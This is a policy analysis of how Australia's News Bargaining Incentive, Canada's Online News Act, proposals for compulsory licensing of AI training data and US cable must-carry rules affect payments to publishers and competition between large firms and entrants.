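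The law came into force on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian tax office. Some accounts say it reaches back to 1 January 2025. Both can be right, because the tests use each company's own accounting year ending within the financial year. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first period would start in January 2025.

A platform can reduce the charge by paying publishers. Each dollar it pays to a small or medium news business takes two dollars off the charge, and each dollar to a larger one takes off A$1.50. To claim anything, the platform must make new payments to at least eight separate news groups. No single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. If C is the charge, eᵢ the payment to group i and kᵢ either 1.5 or 2, the reduction is

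the sum over all groups of min(kᵢ × eᵢ, C / 4)

up to a maximum of C.

A platform with A$4 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe 2.75 per cent of it, or A$110 million. Deals with any one news group can reduce that charge by at most A$27.5 million. The platform could offset the whole charge as follows.

| Recipients | Paid to each | Taken off the charge by each | Total paid | Total taken off |
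|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 large groups | A$15 million | A$22.5 million | A$45 million | A$67.5 million |
| 5 small groups | A$4.25 million | A$8.5 million | A$21.25 million | A$42.5 million |
| All 8 | | | A$66.25 million | A$110 million |

The deals save the platform A$43.75 million, and probably more after tax, because the ATO does not let companies deduct the charge from their taxable income, as they usually can ordinary business expenses.

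The same platform could also cancel the whole charge by paying four large groups about A$18.3 million each, or A$73.3 million in total. It would then need four more deals to reach eight, but the test that JWS describes counts news groups and sets no minimum payment, so those deals could give small publishers contracts worth very little.

The higher offset gives platforms some reason to do better than that. A platform that pays a small publisher A$60,000 takes A$120,000 off its charge. Getting the same reduction from a large publisher would cost A$80,000, provided that publisher has not reached its cap. The small deal saves the platform A$20,000, a third of the deal's value, but a few weeks of lawyers' time could use that up. The critic quoted by PIJI made the same objection, that no higher offset would make it worthwhile to negotiate and administer hundreds of small agreements.

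Large publishers helped settle these terms. The April draft required only four deals, with the cap at 25 per cent. On 3 August the government raised the minimum to six and lowered the cap to about 17 per cent, so at least six publishers would have had to share the money. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the businesses employing the most journalists. The government then restored the 25 per cent cap and raised the minimum to eight, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). Country Press Australia, which represents regional papers, welcomed the larger number of deals. But with the cap back at 25 per cent, four publishers could again account for the entire offset.

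### Payment by headcount

If a platform pays the charge instead, the money goes to publishers through a separate fund. The first ten per cent is split equally between the news agency Australian Associated Press and grants to very small organisations. The government divides the rest among registered publishers that apply, according to their number of full-time-equivalent editorial workers. Each worker counts as 1.2 workers if the employer is small or medium-sized, is regional, or serves diverse communities.

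Suppose the fund holds A$100 million and the applicants' workers count as 5,000 after weighting. A publisher receives A$20,000 per worker, or A$24,000 if it has the higher weighting. A company with 1,000 workers at the standard weighting receives A$20 million, and a regional paper with five workers at the higher weighting receives A$120,000.

The definition of an editorial worker includes people who report, verify and edit core news, but not presenters or opinion writers. UTS notes that companies can count eligible freelancers as well as employees, which helps newsrooms that cannot afford many permanent staff. Recipients must also keep up their number of editorial workers over the following year and report on it, with civil penalties if they don't report. The private deals under the 2021 code had no such condition.

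A publisher can have deals with platforms and still claim a full share of the fund. Several submitters had asked the government to prevent this, because the publishers most likely to have deals also have the most staff.

Nobody yet knows whether the platforms will make deals or pay the charge. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* stresses that deals cost less than the charge. Purcell expects the platforms to pay the charge anyway, because a deal in Australia would set a precedent for other countries. Saving A$44 million in Australia might not be worth that precedent to a company that operates in dozens of countries. The charge may still raise a large sum in its first year whatever the platforms decide, because they can count only deals finalised within the accounting period, and some had stopped making them.

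### Canada's purchased exemption

Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, left much less to a minister's discretion. Platforms above its thresholds had to bargain with news outlets unless the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, exempted them. If bargaining failed, the last resort was final-offer arbitration. This made p in the earlier formula close to 1, so the two companies that met the thresholds had to choose between paying for news and removing it from their platforms.

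In August 2023 Meta announced that it would permanently stop providing news in Canada. Google negotiated, and in October 2024 the CRTC gave it a five-year exemption in return for C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a government briefing, says that Google paid C$102 million for the second year in January 2026.

The exemption let Google pay a known amount instead of facing an unknown bill and possible arbitration with hundreds of publishers. Google also didn't have to disclose what any article was worth to it. Canadian Heritage puts online advertising in Canada at C$18.4 billion in 2024, and Reuters Institute's *How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025) puts Google's share of the digital advertising market at about half. On those figures, C$100 million looks modest, at roughly 1.1 per cent of Google's Canadian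 advertising revenue, well under half of the Australian rate.

Blocking news in Canada seems to have done Meta little harm. The Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre partly funded by Google, found that 29 per cent of Canadians surveyed used Facebook for news before the ban and 25 per cent did in 2025. People still find news there through screenshots, group discussions and official announcements. Alfred Hermida, a media scholar at the University of British Columbia, estimates that news organisations meanwhile lost more than 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook.

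The ban affected publishers unevenly. The Tyee, an online magazine in British Columbia, once got about a fifth of its traffic from Facebook but had lost nearly all of that before the ban began. The law was meant to move money from platforms to publishers, but it has led IndigiNews, a small Indigenous outlet, to spend between C$16,000 and C$20,000 a year on Meta advertisements so that Facebook users can see its stories.

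The Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent non-profit, distributes Google's money. It reserves part for the public broadcaster CBC and for Indigenous news organisations, and divides the rest mostly by newsroom size. In the first year it paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses, an average of about C$209,000. Payments ranged from millions of dollars for CBC and the newspaper group Postmedia to hundreds for some community weeklies and college radio stations. The Logic, a business news site with 26 newsroom staff, received C$170,000, and The Tyee, with a staff of about 25, received C$128,000.

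IndigiNews received nothing because it had belonged to a parent company until late 2024, and the money for the period went to the parent. Its publisher, Eden Fineday, estimates the loss at C$55,000, slightly more than a month's operating budget.

The Rover, a Montreal site that relies on freelancers, did not qualify for payments because the rules required two full-time employees. Its two owners were splitting what was left after paying their writers. They have since incorporated the business and hired themselves at the minimum wage in the hope of qualifying next time. The Rover had to pay the fixed cost of incorporating before it knew whether it would receive any money.

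Unusual outlets sometimes qualify under eligibility rules. The government had refused The Conversation Canada the official status of a qualified journalism organisation because it publishes academics instead of staff reporters. But the Collective counted academic interviews and fieldwork as original reporting and found the outlet eligible.

### The Act at the end of 2026

The Online News Act was still in force in early December 2026, but its future had become part of Canada's trade dispute with the United States, which objects to the law. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Politico had reported that Ottawa was close to exempting Meta before trade talks collapsed in August. Under the reported deal, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the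 Collective. The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the report. *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (Shankar, 2026) reports that Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, expected the trade talks to produce a settlement.

MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) objects that such a deal would cost Meta almost nothing, since Meta would pay no compensation under the Act and would choose which publishers to approach about using their work in its AI products. It also expects Google to argue, when its exemption expires in 2029, that AI answers have replaced the links that the Act is based on.

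In another, smaller dispute, a group of local television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, because some news still appears on its platforms despite the ban. CFJC Today's *Local TV stations ask regulator to force Meta to pay* (2026) describes their evidence, which includes posts with text and screenshots from news stories. If the stations win, Meta will have to remove news more thoroughly or start paying for it. The CRTC had not ruled by late November.

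### Did the money sustain journalism?

Supporters of these laws point to the collapse of advertising as a way to pay for reporting. Unifor, a union that represents many Canadian media workers, says in its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) that 142 local news outlets closed in five years. It wants Ottawa to reject any deal under which Meta would pay less than Google does. Jeanette Ageson, publisher of The Tyee, told the Reuters Institute that the money would cover rising staff costs and a few new projects. David Skok, who runs The Logic, said the Act had helped publishers that used to watch competitors sign secret deals with technology companies. The Logic planned to hire more journalists.

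This is direct evidence that the money reached newsrooms, but it doesn't show how much more journalism Canada has as a result. Most of the closures that Unifor counts probably came before the first payments in 2025, so they show why publishers wanted help but are little evidence of whether the payments worked.

The Australian evidence is no better. Purcell notes that News Corp Australia, Nine and Seven West made about 450 journalists redundant while receiving most of the platforms' money. Because the contracts are secret, it is impossible to tell whether the payments went to shareholders or whether the companies would have cut more jobs without them. The headcount conditions in the new fund should make the next evaluation easier.

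Other critics think someone other than the platforms should pay. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues that Canada has largely abandoned its attempt to charge platforms. Canada's 2026 budget included about C$1.5 billion for culture and news, some of it for large broadcasters such as Bell and Rogers. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the Australian charge a discriminatory tax on American firms and objects in particular that platforms owe it even if they carry no news. That rule is hard to defend as payment for content, but without it Meta could avoid the charge by dropping news again.

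### Which publishers gained

The claim that large publishers did better than small ones is well supported, at least for the 2021 code. A few companies received most of the estimated money, while some smaller competitors received nothing. Both groups hire from the same pool of reporters and sell to many of the same advertisers, so publishers that use Google's money to help pay their staff can outbid those that don't have it.

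Canada's case is less clear. Postmedia has far more journalists than The Tyee, so its payment of millions is not necessarily out of proportion to The Tyee's C$128,000. If every publisher receives the same amount per journalist, the payments lower their costs by a similar proportion and give the large publisher no special advantage. The harm falls on newsrooms that fail employment or ownership tests that have little to do with their reporting. Christopher Curtis, The Rover's founder, called the system a gift to foreign-owned legacy media. His complaint is fair for outlets that were excluded, as The Rover was, but more than 400 others qualified.

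Headcount formulas favour established newsrooms over new ones in a subtler way. They pay publishers according to how many people they employ, so one that finds a way to cover a city council with half the staff gets half the money. An entrant also has to hire its journalists before it can claim for them. Nobody has measured either effect, and both may be small.

### What the platforms kept

Under the Incentive, Google and Meta can still choose between making deals with publishers and paying a charge into the fund, which leaves them considerable power. UTS argues that the Incentive has therefore not really shifted the power they had under the 2021 code to pick which publishers to pay. But a platform that pays the charge cannot leave out a publisher it dislikes, because a statutory formula determines who gets the money.

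When Google accepted the exemption in Canada, it gave up any say in who received the money but kept some say over the total. Meta's proposed exemption would be closer to the old arrangement, because Meta could choose its partners and largely set the price.

The evidence that these laws made the platforms themselves harder to displace is much weaker. Google and Meta already dominated online advertising. Canadian Heritage says they took nearly 75 per cent of online advertising revenue in 2024, and the Reuters Institute puts their share of digital advertising at about 80 per cent. Neither source compares the market with and without the law. Hermida's criticism is that the Act does nothing about Google's dominance, not that the Act increased it.

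These laws probably put the largest platforms at a direct disadvantage to new competitors. Google pays C$100 million a year in Canada and, as the only platform the CRTC regulates under the Act, also covers the cost of its own supervision. A new search engine pays nothing. Australia's thresholds also exempt new platforms, but they create a sudden jump in what a growing platform owes. A platform with A$249 million in advertising revenue owes no charge, while one with A$251 million appears to owe it on the full amount, about A$6.9 million. That jump might make a mid-sized competitor hesitate, but it would hardly determine whether anyone challenged Google.

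An indirect effect through publishers' dependence on the platforms is more plausible, and it should be stronger in Australia than in Canada. Google's payment in Canada rises with inflation rather than with advertising revenue, so the recipients have no direct stake in Google's sales until the exemption comes up for renewal. So far, though, Australian publishers have mostly lobbied to make the platforms pay more.

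Some companies fall outside both laws. Australia excludes search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. A search engine that only uses such a model to summarise its results is still covered. Even without this exclusion, most AI assistants would owe little, because they carry little advertising. Purcell says AI summaries have cut publishers' referral traffic by 20 to 60 per cent, and wants the exclusion removed.

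In search, though, the exclusion helps Google's challengers. Google owes 2.75 per cent of its Australian search advertising revenue, while OpenAI can compete for the same users without paying the charge. The charge may not apply to Google's AI assistant either, so Google would keep part of the benefit if people moved from search to chatbots.

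## Compulsory licensing and payment for training data

News bargaining laws make platforms pay for showing news. AI developers copy articles, books, songs and pictures to train their models, and courts in several countries are still deciding whether they owe anything for that.

Governments have three main ways to settle whether developers must pay for copyrighted training data. They can make developers negotiate a licence with each copyright owner, who may refuse or name any price. They can create a compulsory licence, which lets any developer use the works at a price fixed by law or by a public body. Or they can pass a copyright exception that lets developers train on the works for free. In the United States, fair use has the same effect if a court accepts it, but a developer may need to fight an expensive lawsuit to find out.

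### What an entrant pays under each regime

With individual licences, an entrant pays for more than the works themselves. It also has to find the owners and agree terms with them. If finding and dealing with an owner costs c on average, then licences from N owners cost

N × c + the sum of the prices they charge

If clearing rights costs $100 per owner, a developer using works from 200,000 owners spends $20 million before paying any of them. Like a fixed compliance cost, this amount is no lower for a small firm.

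*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, collects evidence on how hard it can be to find copyright owners. About 13 per cent of the books still in copyright in the EU are orphan works, meaning that nobody can identify or find their owners. Clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the work. A developer could avoid this problem by using only public domain works, but it would have far less to train on. One community project gathered 12.4 million captioned images from the public domain, while LAION-5B, a collection taken from the web, has 5 billion.

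Under a compulsory licence, a developer doesn't have to search for copyright owners, because it pays a single body that looks for them. Some collecting societies, such as Germany's VG WORT, have begun to offer voluntary licences for AI use, as Peukert notes in an essay for ProMarket, but these cover only their members' works. Under a copyright exception, the developer doesn't have to find or pay the owners, but it still has to collect and clean the data.

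Firms that trained their models before they had to pay for data have a further advantage. If a new duty covers only future training, they can keep selling models trained on data they got for free, while an entrant has to pay for its data before its first sale. The advantage shrinks as the old data goes out of date. Peukert assumes that training data loses about 1.5 per cent of its value a month, and at that rate it would lose half its value in just under four years. A government could remove the advantage sooner by charging for past training as well.

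### Flat prices and shares of revenue

Whether the price is a fixed sum or a share of revenue matters as much as the amount. Suppose a developer needs content deals costing $500 million a year, and the alternative is a royalty of 2 per cent of revenue.

| | Firm with revenue of $30 billion | Firm with revenue of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the deals | $500 million (1.7% of revenue) | $500 million (ten times revenue) |
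| Cost of the royalty | $600 million (2% of revenue) | $1 million (2% of revenue) |

Both systems make developers pay for training data, but the large firm would pay $100 million a year less under the deals than under the royalty. The deals would also protect it from competition by bankrupting the small firm, which can stay in business under the royalty.

Most developers have not needed a $500 million portfolio so far. Peukert estimates that all the deals AI developers had made by September 2025 were worth at least $300 million in total. But even one deal can be too expensive for a small firm. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, which equals the entire revenue of the small firm in the example.

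A royalty on revenue isn't perfectly neutral either, because it ignores costs. A 2 per cent royalty takes 4 per cent of the profit of a firm that makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, and 20 per cent of the profit of a firm that makes 10 cents. A start-up that is losing money owes it too. The royalty would burden an entrant with high computing bills more than an established developer with high margins, though it would burden the entrant much less than a flat fee would.

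### The case against licensing duties

The digital-rights group EFF argues that requiring developers to license training data would limit competition to companies that own large content libraries or can afford to license them. A developer may train a model on billions of works, and EFF sees no feasible way to identify all the owners, let alone make deals with them.

Its best example is Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI tool for legal research. Ross tried to license the case summaries of Westlaw, one of the two companies that dominated the field. Westlaw refused and sued, and the cost of the lawsuit drove Ross out of business. Westlaw might have refused at any price, because Ross hoped to displace it. A compulsory licence would have helped Ross, because Westlaw could not have refused.

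Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win* also argues against collective licences. It predicts that a collecting society would charge a few pennies per work for an enormous number of works, that only companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI could afford the total, and that creators would get very little of it. This argument depends on the licence being a single fee for the right to train, like the portfolio in the example. It is much weaker against a fee set as a percentage of revenue, since a firm with few sales would owe little.

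Licensing can also give content owners a stake in the companies that pay them. EFF says Spotify gave the major record labels a combined 18 per cent of its shares. A label that owns part of Spotify has less reason to offer good terms to a new streaming service. Publishers with similar stakes in an AI developer would likewise have less reason to offer good terms to its competitors.

Disclosure rules can burden developers even when they require no payment. California's bill A.B. 412, as EFF described it early in the legislative debate, would make developers identify and disclose every registered copyrighted work in their training data. EFF compares the US Copyright Office's register to a card catalogue. Software cannot read it reliably, and its entries often lack the information needed to match a work. A company with two employees would face the same task as Google. Peukert also considers it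 unrealistic to track individual works. A summary of the datasets would cost far less to produce.

### The case for them

Copyright owners reply that the largest developers lead in acquiring data even when nobody has to pay to license it. Copyhype (2025), a blog that defends copyright, describes how Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to build a similar collection. Anthropic kept the collection secret and said the work cost tens of millions of dollars, which few start-ups could afford.

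The example shows that free use does not create equal access, but it does not refute the objection that a licensing duty would widen the gap. A start-up that cannot spend tens of millions on scanning books can still train on the open web if the law allows it. It would lose that option if it had to find and pay every owner.

Copyhype's other argument is stronger. If nobody owns training data, firms can't make a living by preparing it for sale, so each developer has to collect its own. That favours large companies, which can pay for the work out of their other revenue. If rights were enforceable, specialist firms could assemble datasets and sell them at several prices, including some a start-up could afford. Copyhype accuses the large developers of preventing this market from forming. Meta, for instance, started seeking licences for books but gave up after finding most of them on the pirate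 site LibGen.

The Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential* makes a similar case for copyright owners. It points out that licence terms vary from buyer to buyer, and that nobody would expect a start-up to pay as much as a giant. This is a fair criticism of the worked example, in which both firms paid $500 million. An owner may well accept $5,000 from a small developer if the alternative is nothing, but it won't spend $20,000 on lawyers to get it. Most of the deals the Copyright Alliance lists are between established owners and developers. New intermediaries such as Created by Humans are trying to license many authors' works together, which could lower the cost per deal, but they were still at an early stage when the Copyright Alliance described them.

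The Copyright Alliance also doubts that large technology companies oppose licensing out of concern for start-ups. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that licensing every work it needed was "effectively impossible", and Meta warned of chaos. Their opposition is some evidence that they expect a licensing duty to cost them more than they would gain from fewer competitors. Even if they are right, the duty could hurt start-ups more than it hurts them.

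### American settlements and rulings

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded hundreds of thousands of books from pirate sites. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The sum is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026, but 30 times the revenue of a firm that earns $50 million a year. Damages of this kind depend on how many works a company copied rather than its revenue, so copying as many books could put a small developer out of business.

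The settlement concerned piracy and did not decide whether developers must pay to train on books they obtained legally. The Rio Times reports that two California judges ruled in June 2025 that AI companies' copying was fair use, though one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, long after Ross had closed, a federal appeals court ruled against it. The court distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, so the ruling did not settle whether generative AI developers must pay for training data.

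This uncertainty itself favours large firms. Anthropic and Google can pay lawyers for years while they wait for an answer, and can buy licences as insurance. Investors may not fund a start-up until the courts have decided.

### A licence that only exclusive deals trigger

Kristelia García, also writing in ProMarket, worries more about exclusive deals than about payment. If News Corp lets only OpenAI train on its archive, a competitor cannot get the same material at any price. She expects such deals to create "data moats" around the leading developers, particularly because text written before about 2022 contains little AI-generated material and is in fixed supply.

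García proposes a compulsory licence that would apply only to content under an exclusive deal. An owner could give one developer exclusive access for a limited period, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the content at a rate set by a public body such as the US Copyright Royalty Board, and the owner could not refuse.

She would set the rate slightly below what an owner could get in a well-functioning market. Lawyers call this a penalty default, a rule made deliberately unattractive so that people negotiate their own terms instead. If an owner could earn $10 million a year by licensing its archive to several developers but only $8 million under the compulsory licence, it would have a reason to license widely from the start.

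This would be a much smaller intervention than a compulsory licence for everything. Officials would not have to price every work on the internet, and owners could keep full control by avoiding exclusive deals. But six months is still a useful head start, and it is longer than the recent average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones.

It is unclear how many deals the proposal would affect. García counts Reddit's agreement with OpenAI among the exclusive ones, but Reddit also licenses its content to Google for $60 million a year, according to the Copyright Alliance. The price shuts start-ups out of Reddit's archive, and García's licence would not apply, because Reddit is willing to sell to anyone who can pay. An owner could even set its prices to keep start-ups out in this way. Peukert observes in his ProMarket essay that volume discounts and early access can have much the same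 effect as exclusivity.

The licence might not have saved Ross either, because Westlaw kept its summaries for itself rather than selling them exclusively to another developer. Unless García's proposal also treated that as exclusive dealing, it would not apply to owners that compete with the developers who need their data.

### Peukert's comparison of four policies

Peukert prefers a compulsory licence for all works, and his study for the European Parliament uses a mathematical model to compare it with the alternatives. The most that users will pay for AI in the model is

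A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

where D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The term μ measures whether enough new works appear to replace those that go out of date, with 1 meaning that they do. The exponents γ and m set how much it matters if works are missing or old. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so a loss of 2 per cent of the works reduces A by nearly 6 per cent.

The AI firm pays creators a share r of its sales. If κ stands for the strength of competition, on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm charges

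p = A × (1 − κ) / (1 − κ × r)

so a higher royalty means a higher price. Administration takes a tenth of the royalties, the average overhead at 19 European collecting societies. The rest goes to creators, who use it to produce new works.

Peukert bases his estimate of AI's value to its users on an experiment that offered Americans money to give it up. His estimate of how creators react comes from the photo site Unsplash, which released some of its pictures for commercial AI research. Photographers whose pictures were released then uploaded about 21 per cent fewer new pictures than the others.

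The model adds up the annual benefits to users, AI firms and creators, then subtracts the costs of administration and of producing the extra works.

| Policy | Works available for training | Payment | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | All | Royalty set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Individual licensing, equal bargaining power | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated royalty | $84.6 billion |
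| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Those whose owners do not object | None | $73.9 billion |

The exception with an opt-out, which resembles current EU law for commercial developers, comes last because it lets rights holders withdraw some old works and provides no payment for new ones. Peukert warns that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and the details support his warning.

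The $19 billion advantage of the compulsory licence over the exception depends almost entirely on how the Unsplash photographers reacted. With the value Peukert chose for m, a 21 per cent fall in new works reduces the benefits of AI by 21 per cent. He cites three other studies of image platforms that found declines of about the same size, but novelists, scientists and reporters may react differently. If they kept writing without payment, the exception would rank first, because a royalty would raise prices without leading to any new works.

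The royalty that Peukert calls modest takes about half of AI firms' sales. Administering the compulsory licence costs $243 million, which implies total royalties of about $2.4 billion, and AI firms keep $2.3 billion. By the model's formula, prices roughly double while use falls by only about 1 per cent, so users pay nearly all of the royalty. But the firm in the model has no computing costs. A real developer that spent 60 per cent of its revenue on computing could not pay half of its revenue in royalties without raising its prices a great deal.

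This rate reflects how small the AI industry was when Peukert chose his numbers. He assumed American sales of about $2.25 billion before any royalty. The same $2.4 billion for creators would be less than 4 per cent of the worldwide annualised revenue that Anthropic alone had reached by August 2026. A rate closer to the 2 per cent in the worked example might now be enough, if Peukert's estimate of what creators need is right. That estimate is unreliable, because it starts from a figure of $1.14 for the cost of producing a song in 2011.

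Individual licensing does badly in the model because owners charge too much. With equal bargaining power, they would get about 97 per cent of AI sales, and users' benefits would fall from $96.7 billion to $54.9 billion. At such a generous rate, the model's participation formula implies that practically every owner would agree to a licence. The simulation therefore leaves out an entrant's main difficulty, which is finding and dealing with the owners.

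Peukert advises regulators to err slightly on the high side when setting the royalty, because he finds that a rate that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. He calculates that the best rate is about 51 per cent. A 60 per cent rate would reduce the total benefit by only about $0.1 billion a year, since most of the extra money moves from users to creators. A 40 per cent rate would reduce it by about $8 billion, because creators would produce too little and AI would become less useful.

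That advice could be bad for entrants. A higher royalty can push firms with thin margins out of the market while the total benefit stays almost the same. The model cannot capture this effect because it has a single representative AI firm and fixes the strength of competition in advance.

In Peukert's model, the same royalty does more harm when competition is weaker, and the best rate can fall towards zero. He concludes that copyright and competition policy should work together, with antitrust enforcement making moderate royalties easier to justify. But he assumes a κ of 0.988, close to perfect competition, and the model cannot show whether a licensing system would raise or lower κ.

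Peukert makes the argument that compulsory licensing helps entrants in the ProMarket essay instead. He argues that the fixed cost of negotiating content deals favours large developers. It also favours large publishers, because developers won't negotiate with every independent journalist. He expects both markets to become more concentrated, and proposes a blanket licence on equal terms under which larger AI firms would pay more. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the $98.8 billion is not evidence for it.

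### India's proposed blanket licence

India has come closest to proposing such a system. In December 2025 a committee set up by its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper on AI training, which Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) describes. Under the proposal, developers would receive a blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and owners could not withhold their works.

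The committee rejected individual licensing, partly because it would create insurmountable barriers for start-ups. It also rejected voluntary collective licensing, since a collecting society that represented many owners could demand excessive royalties or refuse to license.

Under the proposal, developers would pay a percentage of the global gross revenue from their AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and revise it every three years. Developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a system, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). An entrant would therefore not have to pay for its data before it had customers, and a research group that gave its model away might never pay.

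The royalty would also apply to developers that trained their systems before the law took effect, which would remove much of the advantage of having trained early. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and divide it among organisations representing authors, musicians and other copyright owners. Developers would have to submit a summary of their training data, which should be much easier than listing every work, as California's bill would require.

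Basing the royalty on global revenue could hurt some entrants badly. Suppose the rate is 2 per cent and a foreign start-up earns $50 million worldwide but only $500,000 in India. It would owe $1 million, twice its Indian revenue, and would probably leave. A company that earned all $50 million in India would owe the same amount and could easily afford it. The charge would therefore favour companies that already do much of their business in India over those just starting there. A royalty on Indian revenue would avoid this problem.

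The licence also covers only works that a developer has accessed lawfully. A publisher could presumably still put its archive behind a paywall and charge developers a high price for access, which would restore some of the advantage that large firms have in negotiated deals.

*Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, objects that a single public body cannot know the right price, and that markets should discover it. That is a serious problem for any compulsory licence, but a regulator could not work out what a start-up should pay from a price negotiated between OpenAI and News Corp either. Takshashila also doubts that the money would reach creators. Only owners who registered their works would receive royalties, and the paperwork might deter many from registering. As a warning, it cites a labour welfare fund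 that holds ₹52 billion undistributed.

The proposal had made little visible progress by late 2026. An Indian official said in December 2025 that the government was working to change copyright law within three years, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). The committee had promised a second working paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

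The Delhi High Court took a different approach in a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles. ANI asked for an injunction while the case continued, but Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. He found provisionally that the training counted as fair dealing, India's narrower equivalent of fair use. He also reasoned that developing a large language model would be economically unviable if it required licences from multiple sources, and that an injunction would particularly harm models under development in India.

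The judge's economic point applies to individual licences, so it is a weaker objection to the committee's proposal, under which a developer would need only one licence and would pay in proportion to its revenue. But if his view of fair dealing survives, developers will have little reason to support any royalty, because they can train for free.

Both sides have challenged parts of the ruling, and the appeal was due for a hearing on 5 December 2026. ANI disputes the finding of fair dealing. OpenAI disputes a separate finding that Indian copyright law applies to its training, arguing that it trained its models on servers abroad, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). If both challenges succeeded, a company that trained its models in India would need licences for Indian works, while OpenAI could train on the same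 works abroad without paying.

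## Must-carry rules in cable television and telecoms

A compulsory licence lets a developer use a work against its owner's wishes, whereas a must-carry rule lets a supplier insist on being carried by an unwilling distributor. The US Congress passed a must-carry law for cable television in 1992, after courts had struck down the regulator's earlier rules. The same law gave stations the right to charge for their signal, which helps strong stations, while the right to be carried mainly helps weak ones.

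### The choice every three years

American television stations broadcast over the air, and anyone with an aerial can watch them for free. Cable companies pick up those broadcasts and sell them in a package of channels. Before 1992 they could do this without getting the stations' permission or paying them, as Nexstar's *Opening Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2026) recounts. Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, filed the brief in a dispute over a merger.

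The Cable Act of 1992 made each commercial station choose between must-carry and retransmission consent. Justia's *Cable Carriage of Broadcast Stations Under Federal Law* explains that under must-carry, the local cable company has to include the station but pays it nothing. If the station chooses retransmission consent, the cable company needs its permission, and the station can charge for it. If they cannot agree on a price, the station is off the cable system until they do, which the industry calls a blackout. Noncommercial stations can only have must-carry.

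Stations make this choice every three years. The current period runs from January 2024 to December 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *Must-Carry and Retransmission Consent Elections Due by October 1, 2023*, so stations had until 1 October 2026 to choose for the next one.

What each station should choose depends on who would lose more from a blackout. Suppose that a blackout would cost the cable company L per subscriber per month, mainly because some customers would leave for a competitor that still had the station. The station would lose a per subscriber in advertising. With a deal at a fee of f per subscriber, the cable company is better off by L − f and the station by a + f. If they split the gain equally, then

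L − f = a + f, so f = (L − a) / 2

A station gains from negotiating only if L is larger than a. For a station with popular football games, L might be $5 and a might be $1, which gives a fee of $2. For a station that mostly shows old films, L might be 20 cents and a might be 50 cents. The fee is then minus 15 cents, so the station would have to pay the cable company to carry it. It does better with must-carry, which requires the company to carry it for free.

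### What the Supreme Court accepted

Cable companies, with Turner Broadcasting as the lead plaintiff, argued that must-carry violated their freedom of speech. The rules could require a cable system to use up to a third of its channels for local stations.

The Supreme Court ruled on the case twice. In 1994 it held that the rules did not favour any particular content, so the government had to show only that they served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. But as Kennedy (1997) recalls in the second ruling, *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, a plurality of the justices found the evidence on those points insufficient. The case went back to a lower court for 18 months, which produced tens of thousands of pages of evidence. Five of the nine justices then upheld the rules.

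The majority accepted that Congress could protect free local television for households without cable. It also accepted that cable companies had a reason to drop local stations, because the two competed for advertising. The burden on the cable companies looked small. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, nearly 95 per cent of them did not have to drop any programming to make room for local stations, and cable companies nationwide still carried 99.8 per cent of their previous programming.

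In the text on the O'Connor Institute's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* page, the dissenters argued that losing "a few" stations did not prove the much graver threat Congress had used to justify must-carry, a threat to the structure of local broadcasting itself. They did not deny that some stations would go off the air without the rules.

That is a serious constitutional objection, but a few stations can still matter for competition. If a cable company can drop a small station whenever it likes, the station may not survive long enough to attract an audience. Must-carry removes that risk and places little burden on most cable companies. However, the Court was not ruling on the fees that popular stations could later charge, and its evidence about small burdens does not cover them.

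### How the fees grew

Cable companies paid stations an average of $24.06 per subscriber in 2013 and $268.99 in 2023, according to the *2024 Report on Cable Industry Prices* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. The 2023 figure is about $22 a month, nearly half the $47.06 monthly price of basic cable service at the start of 2024.

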